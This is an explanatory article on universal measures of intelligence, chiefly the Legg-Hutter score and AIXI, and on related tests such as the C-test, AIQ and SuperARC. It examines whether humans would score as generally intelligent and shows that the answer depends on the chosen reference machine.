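# Universal measures of intelligence and whether humans score as generally intelligent under them

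## What is a universal measure of intelligence, and why ask how people score on one?

A universal measure of intelligence scores any agent, whether a person, an animal or a computer program, by averaging its performance over a very broad class of environments. The definition does not refer to human abilities. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed the best-known such measure in *Universal Intelligence*. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) believe that people would score low on such a measure. They infer that humans are not generally intelligent, and that human performance is a poor standard for judging whether a machine is generally intelligent.

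That conclusion sounds odd because most explanations of "general intelligence" start from humans. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, cite a common definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to do everything a human can do, and then ask whether humans are "truly general" themselves. Under that definition, humans qualify automatically, much as the platinum bar kept near Paris was exactly one metre long while "metre" meant the length of that bar. Physicists now define the metre by the distance light travels in a fixed time, so they can measure the old bar and find it slightly off. A universal measure of intelligence would similarly let us test whether humans are generally intelligent.

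One defence of starting from humans is that human intelligence is the only case of general intelligence anyone can study. The preprint *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) treats this sample of one as a condition of the inquiry that needs no apology. That seems right, but a single example cannot show which of its features belong to general intelligence and which are merely human. As late as November 2007, the AI pioneer John McCarthy wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that there was "not yet" a solid definition of intelligence that did not depend on relating it to human intelligence. Legg and Hutter's paper is dated the following month, though they had published short versions since 2005.

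### What an IQ score leaves open

Psychologists have measured human intelligence for more than a century, but an IQ score only compares a person with other people, so it can't show how intelligent people are in general. The original IQ score, which Legg and Hutter trace to William Stern, was a child's mental age divided by their real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Testers today fit the scores to a bell curve centred at 100. If everybody became twice as good at every task in the test, the average would be 100 again once testers recalculated their norms. The average would also be 100 if the whole species were unintelligent by some wider standard.

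The choice of tasks also limits IQ tests. Alfred Binet's 1905 test consisted of thirty short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, counting coins and remembering digits. Tasks that everyone or no one can do are useless for ranking people. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) note in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that regular IQ tests leave out important elements of intelligence that almost all humans share.

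The omission becomes clear when something other than a human takes the test. A person's test score is informative because of regularities among people, which may not hold for anything else. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe a program of about 960 lines, written as part of an undergraduate project in 2003, that scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. It could continue number series and, using a list of 25,143 words, find missing prefixes and suffixes. For question types it did not cover, its makers credited it with the score expected from random guessing. Nobody considered the program intelligent. Similarly, McCarthy notes that a child's ability to repeat a long string of digits goes along with other intellectual abilities, but a very limited computer can do this easily.

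One of those regularities is the g factor (g for "general"). The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and g is the statistical factor behind these positive correlations. He found, for instance, a correlation of 0.67 between students' French and English scores, according to *general intelligence*, a page on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI.

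The g factor, however, describes differences between people and is only weak evidence of how broad their abilities are. If all humans had identical abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and so no g factor, even if those abilities covered every problem in the universe. A species that could do only a narrow range of tasks could still have a strong g factor, if members who did better at one task also tended to do better at the others. The wiki page compares the mistake of judging breadth by g to studying why some pigeons fly faster than others in order to learn how birds fly at all. On that page, g counts as some evidence for general intelligence, but the gap between humans and chimpanzees counts for far more. Machines may not even have a g factor, because a correlation requires a population. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that machines have no natural population, since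 a programmer can write a program that fails the easy questions and passes the hard ones.

### Agents, environments and programs

Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute score, one that didn't depend on how other agents performed. They began with psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and found a common pattern in which an individual interacts with an environment, has goals there, and can't know in advance everything it will meet. They informally defined intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Although this definition was drawn from accounts of human intelligence, it doesn't mention any particular sense, skill or body.

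An agent chooses actions, and the environment it acts on returns an observation and a reward after each one. The reward is a number that indicates how well things are going. Legg and Hutter borrow the idea of reward from animal training. A dog does not understand an explanation of a trick, so its owner gives it treats until it works out what to do. Rewards can likewise give a goal to an agent that has no language.

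They illustrate the scheme with a game. Somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent and the guess is the action. The environment is the coins and whatever tosses them and pays out. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is a dollar or nothing.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from everything it has seen. "Always guess one" is a policy, and it is the best one for fair coins, since one head comes up half the time and zero or two heads come up a quarter of the time each. A more careful player would keep count of the results. If both coins land heads with the same probability *p*, two heads come up with probability *p*² and exactly one with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so "two" becomes the better guess once *p* exceeds two-thirds. The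 player who keeps count may do slightly worse on fair coins, after a misleading run of early throws, but does much better on biased ones. That player therefore does better over a range of environments, and so is more intelligent under the informal definition.

Legg and Hutter include every computable environment that meets a technical condition keeping the total reward finite. Something is computable if a computer program could carry it out with unlimited time and memory. Long division is computable because the same few steps work for a number of any length. An environment can also involve chance, as long as a program can compute the odds. The coin game counts because a short program can state the odds of heads and tails, even though no program can produce the exact sequence a real coin will give. Most environments outside this class have no finite description, so nobody could set one up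 as a test, and they would contain little structure for an agent to learn.

Infinitely many environments remain, and they cannot all carry the same weight in an average. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, and they define simplicity using a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. A universal one can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it. A laptop with endless memory would be universal, because it could run any program, including one that does the single job of a pocket calculator. The reference machine is the particular universal machine chosen to run the programs.

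The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a program of a line or two can print it. A string of a trillion coin tosses, written as zeros and ones, almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs to produce every string. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. Environments also have shortest programs, and the one for chess is longer than the short one for the coin game.

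The preference for simplicity comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. A familiar IQ question is what number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone says 10, using the rule that the *k*-th number is 2*k*. But the rule 2*k* + 2(*k* − 1)(*k* − 2)(*k* − 3)(*k* − 4) also fits, because the added product is zero for the first four numbers. Under this rule, the fifth number is 58. Legg and Hutter use this example to point out that a tester who marks 10 as correct is rewarding the use of Occam's razor.

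They build the same preference into their weights. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight, so an environment with a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit program. A weighting that gives every computable environment some weight, and generally gives simpler ones more, is called a universal prior. The Legg–Hutter score is the weighted sum of an agent's expected rewards across all computable environments. An agent therefore loses a lot by missing simple patterns and very little by failing at a single elaborate task.

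Legg and Hutter apply the word "universal" to the machine and the prior, but *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) uses it for a test that an examiner could give to any subject, from a flea to a robot. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo class the Legg–Hutter score as a definition, not a test, and Legg and Hutter agree. Nobody can put an agent through infinitely many environments, and no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Any claim about how people would score must therefore come either from reasoning from the definition or from the results of a finite test that approximates it.

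### Low scores, generality and yardsticks

The case against human generality combines three claims that should be kept separate. The low-score claim is that people would do badly on a universal measure. The not-general claim is that people are therefore not generally intelligent. The poor-yardstick claim is that human performance is therefore a poor reference for judging other systems. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the next.

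The claim that humans score low depends partly on mathematics and partly on experiment. Stuart Armstrong made it in a 2014 post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, about the scale behind AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent with the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter were less sure. They expected people to do well in extremely simple environments and suspected that the human brain, much of which serves the human senses, might do less well in complex ones. But they thought it was difficult to know without experiments. "Low" is also ambiguous, because a score far below the theoretical maximum may still be higher than that of anything else in existence.

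Someone who accepts that humans score low on a universal measure can still call them generally intelligent. A woman who speaks twenty languages knows about 0.3 per cent of the world's roughly seven thousand, but people call her a polyglot because she speaks far more languages than most people do. The *general intelligence* page uses "general" in the same comparative way. It describes humans as "not perfectly general", since they learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, but able to master a far wider variety of subjects than chimpanzees can, including many for which evolution gave them no instinct. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, drew a similar distinction in December 2025 when he accused the AI researcher Yann LeCun of confusing general with universal intelligence. The Decoder covered the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. A low score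 alone does not rule out general intelligence in the comparative sense, though whether that is the sense that matters is open to argument.

One can also consider people specialists and still use them as a yardstick. James Watt rated steam engines in horsepower because his customers wanted to know how many horses an engine would replace. It didn't matter for that purpose that horses are good at only a few kinds of work. Similarly, if the question is which human jobs a machine could take over, human performance is the obvious reference, however narrow it may be. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, do something similar. They reject AGI as a flawed concept and no longer treat human performance as the model of generality, but they still use it as the level to beat. They propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead, which they define as intelligence that can learn to exceed humans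 at anything important that humans do, and that can also fill the gaps where humans are incapable.

The claim that humans are a poor yardstick need not depend on their scoring low on a universal measure. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level" has no definite meaning, because people differ in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to average them. He adds that humans satisfy no formal notion of generality, since their competence reflects adaptation to a narrow range of tasks. This second point is hard to reconcile with the rest of his paper, where he argues that generality exists only relative to a stated task distribution and resource budget. Under that definition, a person might well count as general relative to the tasks of ordinary human life.

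## How do universal measures turn behaviour into a score?

As a formula, the Legg–Hutter score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, and π is its policy. Each μ is one environment, and Σ means a sum over all of them. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest program, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent is expected to collect in that environment over an endless series of turns.

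Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, because rewards could otherwise add up without limit over endless turns. Researchers more often keep totals finite by discounting, which means shrinking a reward by a fixed factor for every turn of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten turns away and 0.004 if it is a hundred turns away. The choice of factor can therefore decide which agent scores higher. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that soon receives 0.9 a turn with one that explores for eighty turns, averaging 0.2, and then receives 1 every turn. After 100 turns the totals are about 90 and 36, but after 1,000 turns they are about 900 and 936. Any fixed factor gives little weight to rewards beyond some distance, and there will always be tasks that require looking further ahead. A cap on the total lets each environment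 spread its reward over time differently. One might give half its reward on the first turn, while another might give none until the thousandth.

The weights of all environments add up to less than 1 on the kind of reference machine that Legg and Hutter use, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

### A toy case

Suppose there were only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the third and nothing in the other two scores 1/8 × 1 = 0.125. A modest learner that earns 0.6 in each of the first two and nothing in the third scores 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/4 × 0.6 = 0.45, more than three times as much. The learner would still score higher than the specialist if it earned only 0.17 in each of the first two.

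The full sum is weighted much more heavily towards simple environments. An environment whose shortest program is 100 bits long can add at most 2^(−100) to anyone's score, which is less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the sixteen or so simplest environments would carry about 95 per cent of the weight, leaving 5 per cent for all the others, "where more interesting things might happen". They add that a genius who was bad at simple things would get a poor score.

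A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter describe one with intricate rules that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its complexity gives it a small weight, but every agent earns that weight in full. Some very simple environments also reward agents regardless of what they do, and these carry a lot of weight. Even an agent that acts at random therefore scores above zero, so a score of 0.3 means little without the random agent's score for comparison.

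An examiner could handle the infinitely many environments, and the endless turns in each, by stopping early and accepting an approximation. Kolmogorov complexity is harder to handle, because confirming that a program is the shortest one for an environment means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which ones. A program still running after a million steps might stop on the next step or never. An examiner who has found a 40-bit program for an environment knows that K is at most 40, but usually can't rule out a 25-bit program, which would make the environment's weight about 33,000 times larger.

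### How simple agents rank

One can still argue that one agent must score higher than another, as Legg and Hutter do for a few simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom because it misses even the simplest patterns, and only an agent trying to fail would score lower. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, also scores very low because it excels in one complicated environment with a tiny weight and fails nearly everywhere else.

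Both rank below an agent that Legg and Hutter call "basic". It keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. 90% of the time it takes the action with the best record for the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. This is a very simple way to learn, but it can pick up some regularity in almost every environment.

The basic agent can't learn some simple policies. For example, an environment might have two buttons, "up" and "down", and give a reward only when the agent presses a different button from the one it pressed last time. The best policy is to alternate, but the basic agent can't discover it because its table has no column for the agent's previous action. An agent whose table covers the last two turns can learn to alternate, and it can also learn anything the basic agent can, so it ranks higher.

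Both of these agents look only one reward ahead, so they miss larger rewards in an environment modelled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward each turn. Climbing earns nothing, but on the next turn the agent slides down and earns sixteen times the reward for resting on that turn. An agent that always goes for the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from an occasional random climb. An agent that adds up its estimates of the next two rewards will climb, and it ranks highest of the simple agents.

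This ordering agrees with common sense, which is some evidence that the definition measures the right thing. However, the arguments are informal, and they rely on each new learner being able to do everything the previous one could and more. Legg and Hutter concede that it is usually difficult to establish which of two more complex agents has the higher score.

Humans are among the agents that are harder to rank. Legg and Hutter count a human pressing buttons on a keyboard as an agent, but they don't say where humans would rank. They only express doubts about how well people would cope with complex environments and wonder whether a human would score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms.

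### AIXI

AIXI, which combines a theory of prediction with a theory of choice, gets the highest score. According to Legg's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Ray Solomonoff worked out the theory of prediction in the 1960s. His method considers every program that could have produced the data so far and combines their predictions of what comes next, giving shorter programs more weight. The predictions don't affect what happens, just as an astronomer's forecasts don't affect the planets. In the late 1990s Hutter added actions, so that the agent could influence what it would see.

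On each turn, AIXI multiplies the prior weight of every computable environment by the probability that that environment would have produced the history so far. It then works out which action leads to the highest expected future reward, averaged over all the environments using the updated weights.

Suppose an agent in the toy case can press one of two buttons. The left button would lead to a future reward of 0.9 in the first environment and 0.2 in the other two, while the right would lead to 0.1 in the first and 0.5 in the others. At the start, the weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 give the environments shares of about 57, 29 and 14 per cent. The left button has an expected reward of 0.6 and the right one 0.27, so the agent presses left. Now suppose the agent had first made a few observations whose probability was 0.1 in the first environment, 0.4 in the second and 0.8 in the third. Multiplying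 these probabilities by the weights gives 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1, or shares of 20, 40 and 40 per cent. The expected reward is now 0.34 for the left button and 0.42 for the right, so the agent presses right. AIXI makes the same kind of calculation with infinitely many environments and looks ahead through all possible sequences of future actions and observations.

No agent can have a higher Legg–Hutter score than AIXI, because AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises average reward under the same prior weights the score uses. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI's equations, so AIXI's first place is poor evidence that the measure captures intelligence. Hutter's theorems about AIXI's behaviour are better evidence. He proved that AIXI converges to the best possible behaviour in any environment where a general agent can do so,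 and that no agent can do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Legg points out, though, that guarantees of rapid convergence are impossible in some settings.

An agent with the highest average score can still do terribly in some environments. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" You get the note if you say yes, and he keeps it if you say no. After twelve rounds the pattern is clear, but if you say yes to the thirteenth note, he will shoot you. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. An agent that reasons like AIXI would presumably say yes, because a rule with an exception at round thirteen takes a longer program than a rule without one. It would lose in this environment but gain in the simpler ones that begin the same way.

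AIXI also needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it. Legg and Hutter don't think this should affect its score, because they don't think the resources an agent uses belong in the definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply that if computing time doesn't matter, then trying every possibility in turn counts as a good way to build an intelligent system. In practice, a working test has to limit time, and the four best-known measures related to the Legg–Hutter score do so in different ways.

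### Tests made of sequences: the C-test and SuperARC

José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague introduced the C-test in 1998, before the Legg–Hutter score existed. Its questions look like those in an ordinary IQ test. In one, the test-taker sees the letters a, d, g, j and has to give the next, which is m. In another, the letters are a, a, z, c, y, e, x. These alternate between a series that goes backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and one that goes forwards two letters at a time (a, c, e), so the next letter is g. In other questions, the missing letter is in the middle of the series.

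Conventional testers find out how hard a question is by trying it on people. For the C-test, Hernández-Orallo instead calculated the complexity of each sequence, which gave the two above complexities of 9 and 12. He used a measure called Kt, devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the length of a program in bits to the logarithm of the number of steps it takes. With logarithms to base 2, a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a total of 20 + 10 = 30, and a 25-bit program that finishes in four steps has a total of only 27. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable. Once an examiner has found a program with a total of 30, any other program still running after 2³⁰ steps must have a higher total, so the examiner can safely stop it.

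The test includes a question only if the simplest pattern that fits it is clearly simpler than any other that fits. This keeps the answer unambiguous and makes it depend less on the choice of reference machine.

Legg and Hutter regard their measure as a generalisation of the C-test, just as AIXI generalises Solomonoff's predictor. Their main complaint is that the C-test only requires spotting patterns. The test-taker has nothing to explore and no reason to give up a small reward now for a larger one later. A specialised system can also do well on the test. After an undergraduate's 2003 program did respectably on IQ tests, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accepted that C-tests measure perhaps only part of intelligence. Computing time affects how C-tests grade a question's difficulty, but the definition doesn't include the speed of whoever answers it.

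SuperARC, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, applies a similar approach to today's AI models. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues call their test "human-agnostic" because they choose sequences by mathematical complexity, not by what people find hard or important. In some tasks a model has to predict the next digits of a sequence, and in others it has to supply a formula or computer program that generates the whole sequence. A short program shows that the model has found a pattern, while one that prints the digits one by one has compressed nothing, and the researchers class it as trivial.

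One method estimates complexity by running a huge number of small programs and counting how often each output appears. If one program in 1,024 produces a short string, the string's estimated complexity is 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. For longer sequences, the method combines the estimates for short pieces. In one experiment using binary sequences with a hidden pattern, the forecasting model Lag-Llama predicted the last digit about 70 per cent of the time. Two other models, TimeGPT-1 and Chronos, were right barely half the time, which is what guessing would achieve.

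SuperARC uses its own complexity estimates both to select the patterned sequences and as the gold standard for predicting them, which makes the gold standard's lead over other methods less impressive than it looks. It also shares the C-test's main gap, since a model only has to predict or describe sequences and never has to act in an environment and respond to the results of its actions.

### Tests with actions: the anytime test and the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

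Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that would work for subjects of any intelligence or speed and give an estimate whenever the examiner stopped it. Their "anytime test" puts the agent into one environment after another, as the Legg–Hutter definition requires, but restricts which environments qualify.

Rewards run from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must have an expected average reward of 0, so a positive score means that the agent did better than chance. The agent must also always be able to influence its future rewards within a set number of actions. This excludes environments that give every agent the same rewards, and environments with dead ends where actions no longer affect rewards. Complexity is again program length plus the logarithm of running time, but running time here means the environment's slowest response to an action. An environment that takes hours to respond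 counts as complex, even if its program is short.

One example is a nine-by-nine grid whose edges wrap round. Two objects called Good and Evil move along fixed, repeating paths, and the agent can step in four directions or stay put. Its reward is 1/(distance to Good + 1) minus 1/(distance to Evil + 1), so an agent that shares a cell with Good while Evil is five cells away gets 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. In one of the simplest versions, Good always moves left and Evil always moves right. An agent can do well there by moving at random until its reward exceeds 0.5, which happens only when it shares a cell with Good, and then moving left for as long as that works.

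The test adapts to the agent. It starts at complexity 1 and allows a microsecond for the first environment. After each environment, the time allowance grows by half. The complexity level rises or falls by half the average reward, so a reward of 0.5 raises it by 25 per cent and a reward of −0.5 lowers it by 25 per cent. No environment comes up twice, and the final score is the average reward over all of them. An agent could fail on purpose to return to easy environments, but the negative rewards would lower its score.

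These environments leave out social life. A randomly generated environment has almost no chance of containing another intelligent being, whereas humans evolved among other people and animals. In one study, children and chimpanzees had very similar skills in dealing with the physical world, but the children had better social skills. If that is where humans have their greatest advantage, a test without other minds won't measure it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest adding agents of similar ability to some of the environments.

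*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) kept closer to the original formula. Its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) test generates environments at random, which avoids the problem of measuring their complexity. If a computer writes programs by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular 10-bit program will turn up about once in 1,024 attempts and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million. Simple environments thus appear more often, in roughly the right proportions, without anyone having to find the shortest program. The agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sample. This method takes much less computation than measuring complexity directly. According to Legg and Veness, the C-test's makers had to run more than two trillion programs to establish the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

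The environments are programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, to which Legg and Veness added a ninth that produces random values. On each turn, the program reads the agent's recent actions and outputs an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. The sample excludes programs that take more than 1,000 steps in a turn, though about 90 per cent stay within the limit. The first bit of each program determines whether the signs of all its rewards are reversed, so random behaviour has an AIQ of zero.

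Legg and Veness tried the test on six agents. Apart from one that acted at random, the simplest was Freq, which ignores its observations and mostly repeats whichever action has given the highest average reward. Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) are versions of a standard learning method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation. The most elaborate was MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures. With 100,000 turns in each environment, the scores rose in that order, from zero for the random agent to the highest for MC-AIXI. With fewer turns, all the learners did worse, and MC-AIXI no longer scored highest because it learns slowly.

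Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiment. His results for Freq and the three standard learners matched the originals well, but those for MC-AIXI differed. Changing the number of available actions had some effect, whereas Legg and Veness had reported no qualitative difference. He concluded that the test seemed reliable overall but was sensitive to its settings and to the reference machine. The order of the simple learners is therefore fairly certain, but the exact rank of MC-AIXI, the only one of the six agents that resembles the theoretical ideal, is less certain.

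The AIQ limits the environment's computing time but not the agent's, and it doesn't penalise an agent for computing more. When Legg and Veness let MC-AIXI simulate more futures before each action, its score consistently went up. The anytime test does count the agent's time, since a slow agent gets less done in the time allowed. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also offer a version that counts turns instead of seconds. They suggest giving an unknown agent both versions, because an agent that does badly only on the timed version is slow rather than unintelligent.

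### Which of these tests a person can take

People have taken the C-test. They can also take the anytime test, which its designers intended for humans, other animals and machines. The designers compare it to a random collection of video games that starts with easy ones played for a short time. An ape taking the test could receive fruit as a reward.

SuperARC tests AI models, though a person could attempt the same sequences. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues don't necessarily expect humans to do well, but they say people are "in principle, mechanistically capable" of solving the sequences, and they place the tasks within human abilities if there are no time constraints. That standard is very generous, because a person with endless time and paper could carry out any computer program by hand. By this reasoning, every computable task would be within human abilities.

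The AIQ isn't practical for people in the form that Legg and Veness used. They ran most agents through 10,000 sampled programs. At one action a second, a person would need about 28 hours without a break to finish one run of 100,000 turns, and more than thirty years to finish 10,000 runs. A few short runs would be feasible but would give a much rougher estimate. People might also find the environments discouraging, since Legg and Veness found those with the shortest programs dull and many of those with programs of around thirty symbols incomprehensible.

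Slow reactions lower people's scores in the anytime test as well. Because the time allowance starts at a microsecond and grows by half each time, the first 34 environments are over in about two seconds, and nobody could react in any of them. Suppose a person scores 0 in those and then averages 0.5 over the next ten, which take just under two more minutes. Their overall score is then 5/44, or about 0.11. A program that averaged 0.5 from the start would score 0.5. The gap shrinks as the test goes on, and it disappears in the version that counts turns instead of time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expected a human to score above zero after several minutes, but they did not settle how long a person would need to play for the result to be reliable.

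## Does the score depend on which environments are counted as simple?

The Legg–Hutter score gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the program for the game can be one word long, whereas in most languages it takes pages of rules. Anyone who uses the score must first choose a reference machine, whose language determines which environments count as simple.

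The choice of reference machine changes Kolmogorov complexity itself by at most a constant, a result known as the invariance theorem. One universal machine can run another's programs using an interpreter, a program that translates between the two languages. If the interpreter is 300 bits long, anything with a 1,000-bit program on the first machine has a program of at most 1,300 bits on the second. The extra 300 bits are the same for every object, so they hardly matter for one whose shortest program has a million bits.

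Solomonoff's method of prediction is similarly protected against changes of machine. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the machine shifts the upper limit on how many mistakes the method makes when predicting a computable sequence only by a constant. A fixed number of extra mistakes doesn't affect the success rate over an endless sequence.

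The Legg–Hutter score lacks this protection because each extra bit halves an environment's weight. In the earlier toy case, the weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 correspond to programs of one, two and three bits, and the modest learner beat the specialist by 0.45 to 0.125. On another machine, the same environments might have programs of five, six and one bits. No program's length changes by more than four bits, but the weights become 1/32, 1/64 and 1/2, so the specialist scores 0.5 and the learner about 0.03.

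### One environment can decide the ranking

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) proves that, for any environment, there is a reference machine on which every agent's score is almost exactly half its reward in that one environment.

If the environment is chess against a fixed opponent, Hibbard's machine runs it when the program is the single digit 1. When a program starts with between one and twenty zeros followed by a 1, the machine runs forever without output. When a program starts with twenty-one zeros, the machine skips them and runs the rest normally. The machine is still universal, because any ordinary program will work with twenty-one zeros in front of it. But those zeros divide the program's weight by about two million, so all the other environments together carry less than a millionth of the weight. Deep Blue came near the bottom of Legg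 and Hutter's ranking, but on this machine a version that always won would score about 0.5, almost the highest score possible. An agent that could learn everything except chess would score about zero.

Nobody would choose such a machine in good faith, but Hibbard points out that on any reference machine, a finite number of environments determine almost all of the score.

Hibbard tried giving equal weight to all environments of the same size, using environments with a limited number of internal states. He set a minimum size so that a few tiny environments couldn't dominate the score, and a maximum size so that the list was finite. He proved that if no environment ever returns to an earlier state, all agents get the same score. This is because for every environment that gives a reward of 1 at some point, the list also contains another that gives 0 at that point and is otherwise identical. An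 agent reaches that point only once, so it can't know which of the two it is in.

Hibbard argues that the second law of thermodynamics prevents the physical universe from ever repeating a state, so the condition is less artificial than it looks. His result, which is related to the no-free-lunch theorem, means that a measure can't rank agents in such environments unless it favours those where the past is some guide to the future. Somebody has to decide which environments those are and how much to favour them.

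### How to make AIXI follow any policy

Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice of prior can make even AIXI perform badly. They take any computable policy, such as "always press the left button", and construct an environment that behaves like the usual weighted mixture of all computable environments as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent deviates once, its reward is zero from then on.

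The prior gives this trap a large weight and the ordinary mixture a small one, say in the ratio 100 to 1. As long as AIXI presses left, the two make identical predictions, so nothing it observes can change the ratio. Pressing right has a 100/101 probability of leading to zero reward forever and otherwise has a value of at most 1, so its expected value is less than 0.01. AIXI will therefore keep pressing left if it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

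Leike and Hutter call this weighting a "dogmatic prior" because it makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy to avoid an expected punishment. AIXI may never find out that the punishment wouldn't come, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. A predictor can recover from a bad prior because it sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed correctly. Leike and Hutter conclude from this difference that AIXI can have no invariance theorem.

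The policy can be a bad one. For example, a task might give a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted binary digit, and a policy might get only every third digit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior would follow that policy and average 1/3, although an agent that tossed a coin would average 1/2. This does not work if AIXI maximizes only its next reward, because a threat about later rewards then doesn't affect its choices.

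AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score under its own prior. If AIXI with a dogmatic prior behaves almost exactly like some computable policy, that policy must also score close to the maximum under that prior. Leike and Hutter prove that for every computable policy, including the policy of doing nothing, one can choose a prior under which its score is arbitrarily close to the maximum. The maximum under that prior need not be close to 1.

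AIXI can also score arbitrarily close to the minimum. One way is to keep the measure fixed and give AIXI a dogmatic prior that makes it follow a terrible policy. Another is to keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. Leike and Hutter do this with an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and 1 forever if it is any other action. When this environment has nearly all the weight, AIXI scores almost 0 and the best agent scores almost 1. Hibbard had suggested something similar in 2008, using a table of AIXI's early moves.

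Leike and Hutter prove less about low scores for other computable policies. They show that on any fixed machine, some computable policies come arbitrarily close to the lowest score any policy gets, and others come arbitrarily close to the highest. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends this by showing that if agents can randomise their actions, computable policies come arbitrarily close to every score between the two extremes. Neither work states that changing the machine can push any given computable policy down to the minimum. However, the proof for AIXI relies only on AIXI's first action, so the same argument should work for any agent whose first action is predictable.

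### What this means for a person's score

If human behaviour is computable, Leike and Hutter's theorem applies to each person's policy, so there is a reference machine on which that person scores almost as high as AIXI.

A low score is just as easy to arrange, even for a person who behaves unpredictably. Someone with two buttons and a blank screen can produce about a million different sequences of twenty presses, so there must be at least one that they have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing. An environment could give the full reward of 1 for that exact sequence and nothing for any other. If it had 99 per cent of the weight, the person would score no more than about 0.01, while an agent built to press that sequence would score at least 0.99. A second environment could give the full reward for every sequence except that one. If it had 99 per cent of the weight instead, the same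 person, with the same intelligence, would score at least about 0.99, and the agent would score no more than 0.01.

The claim that humans score low on the Legg–Hutter measure is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies a reference machine. It is like saying that a town is far away without saying from where. Even with a machine specified, it may be very hard to find out whether the claim is true.

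Leike and Hutter prove that, in the class of all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. This rules out one way of ranking an agent above people without choosing weights for the environments. If agent A does better than agent B in one environment, there is another that leads both to a point where they act differently, then gives B a reward of 1 forever and A nothing. A person therefore beats AIXI in some environments, and so does an agent that always presses the same button.

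This also weakens one argument for AIXI. Hutter had proved that no agent can do at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. The same is true of every other agent, so his result is not evidence that AIXI is especially intelligent.

### Is there a natural reference machine?

One can object that these machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural and hope the examples will help others find a natural one. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural without already assuming which environments should be simple.

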